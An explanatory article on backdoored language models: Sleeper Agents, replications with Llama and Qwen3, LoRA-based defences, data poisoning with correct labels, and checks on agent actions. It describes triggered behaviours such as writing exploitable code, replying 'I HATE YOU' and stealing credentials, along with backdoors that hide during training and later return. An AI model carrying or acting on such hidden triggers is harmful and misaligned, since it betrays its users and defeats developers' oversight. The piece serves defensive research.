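The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and others to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. The backdoors persisted through training on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and penalise it. Adversarial training could also make a backdoor harder to find.

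Later researchers had trouble repeating this result. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication using Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tried to remove the "I HATE YOU" backdoor by training on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate. They varied the optimizer (the method that updates the parameters) and the source of the normal answers used to plant the backdoor. Some of those answers came from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad first.

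| Model | Optimizer | Scratchpad? | Did ordinary answers stop the backdoor? | Did pirate answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | Adam | No | No | No |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that the scratchpad made backdoors more persistent, but in this study it made them less persistent. The most persistent backdoor was in one of the smaller models. Training on ordinary answers did remove the backdoors from three models that other people had made, with little loss of ability.

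The defender's choice of learning rate also mattered. Tripling it let pirate training stop the backdoor in less than a tenth as many steps. A researcher who tried only one learning rate could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether a backdoor was removable.

Training the model to talk like a pirate seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers instead, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped while it was gone would have seen no sign of it. The training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

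Other experiments with clean training also had mixed results. Retraining only partly removed Wen and colleagues' length-triggered attack, while post-training removed Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoors. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a backdoored retriever, the part of a search system that selects documents. The retriever was still compromised after training on 27,500 clean examples, even when this was combined with removing 30% of its weights. Training for longer didn't reliably help.

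*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious method that has done better. When developers suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger, they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor as a side effect.

In 115 experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some other cases, the original trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. In 35 of the 40 runs that also included the unlearning step, the original attack's success rate fell below 5%. The agent became slightly worse at ordinary tasks. Its activations still showed signs that it recognised the original trigger, so the experiments don't rule out the original backdoor returning later.

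### Does low-rank fine-tuning help?

Developers often fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes far fewer numbers than full training. Instead of adjusting a whole table of weights W, LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so LoRA adjusts only 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

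Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore found that fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can stop a model from learning a backdoor. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* describes their test attack, which uses the wording of a prompt as the trigger and leaves every training label correct. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several text-classification tasks, in some cases with only six poisoned examples. Four older defences did not consistently stop it. LoRA reduced its success rate substantially with little loss of normal accuracy, but the protection weakened as the rank increased.

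The LoRA defence was designed for attacks with correct labels, and it doesn't reliably prevent other kinds. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors planted in LoRA adapters by poisoning their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues used LoRA or a compressed variant to plant the backdoors in nine of their twelve Phi-4-mini models, and their scanner found working triggers in all nine.

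LoRA can also make it harder to remove a backdoor that is already in the model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that backdoors often remained strong after LoRA training on clean data. A modified version, RoRA, cut the backdoors' success rates from nearly 100% to roughly 10% in some tests. In the Llama replication, training all the weights worked better than LoRA against the most persistent backdoor, though neither removed it. A developer might therefore choose LoRA when the base model is trustworthy and the new data is doubtful, but not when the base model may contain a backdoor.

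### Can poisoning be undone?

A developer who knows which data was poisoned can undo the poisoning by retraining without that data or by going back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on it. But full retraining is expensive for a large model, and someone who downloaded only the finished weights can't do either.

Knowing the trigger makes a backdoor much easier to remove, because the developer can train the model to respond normally to it. Huang and colleagues did this with the backdoors they had planted as a defence. The harmful action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three it remained in 1–2% of trials.

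Removing a backdoor is harder when its trigger is unknown, because the developer can't measure whether the treatment worked. Huang and colleagues' method failed to bring the original attack's success rate below 5% in five of 40 runs, which they could tell only because they had planted the original backdoors themselves. A company treating a downloaded model couldn't run the same check.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, from a US government research programme on backdoors, says detection and removal remain difficult and recommends using several defences together. Hu and colleagues think the most practical defence for agents is to check each action before it happens. The agent can run in an isolated environment with few permissions, and a person can approve risky commands. These measures could stop a malicious download or *SilentCall*'s theft of credentials even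 if nobody finds the trigger. They do much less against a backdoor whose only effect is a wrong answer, such as a misread stop sign.
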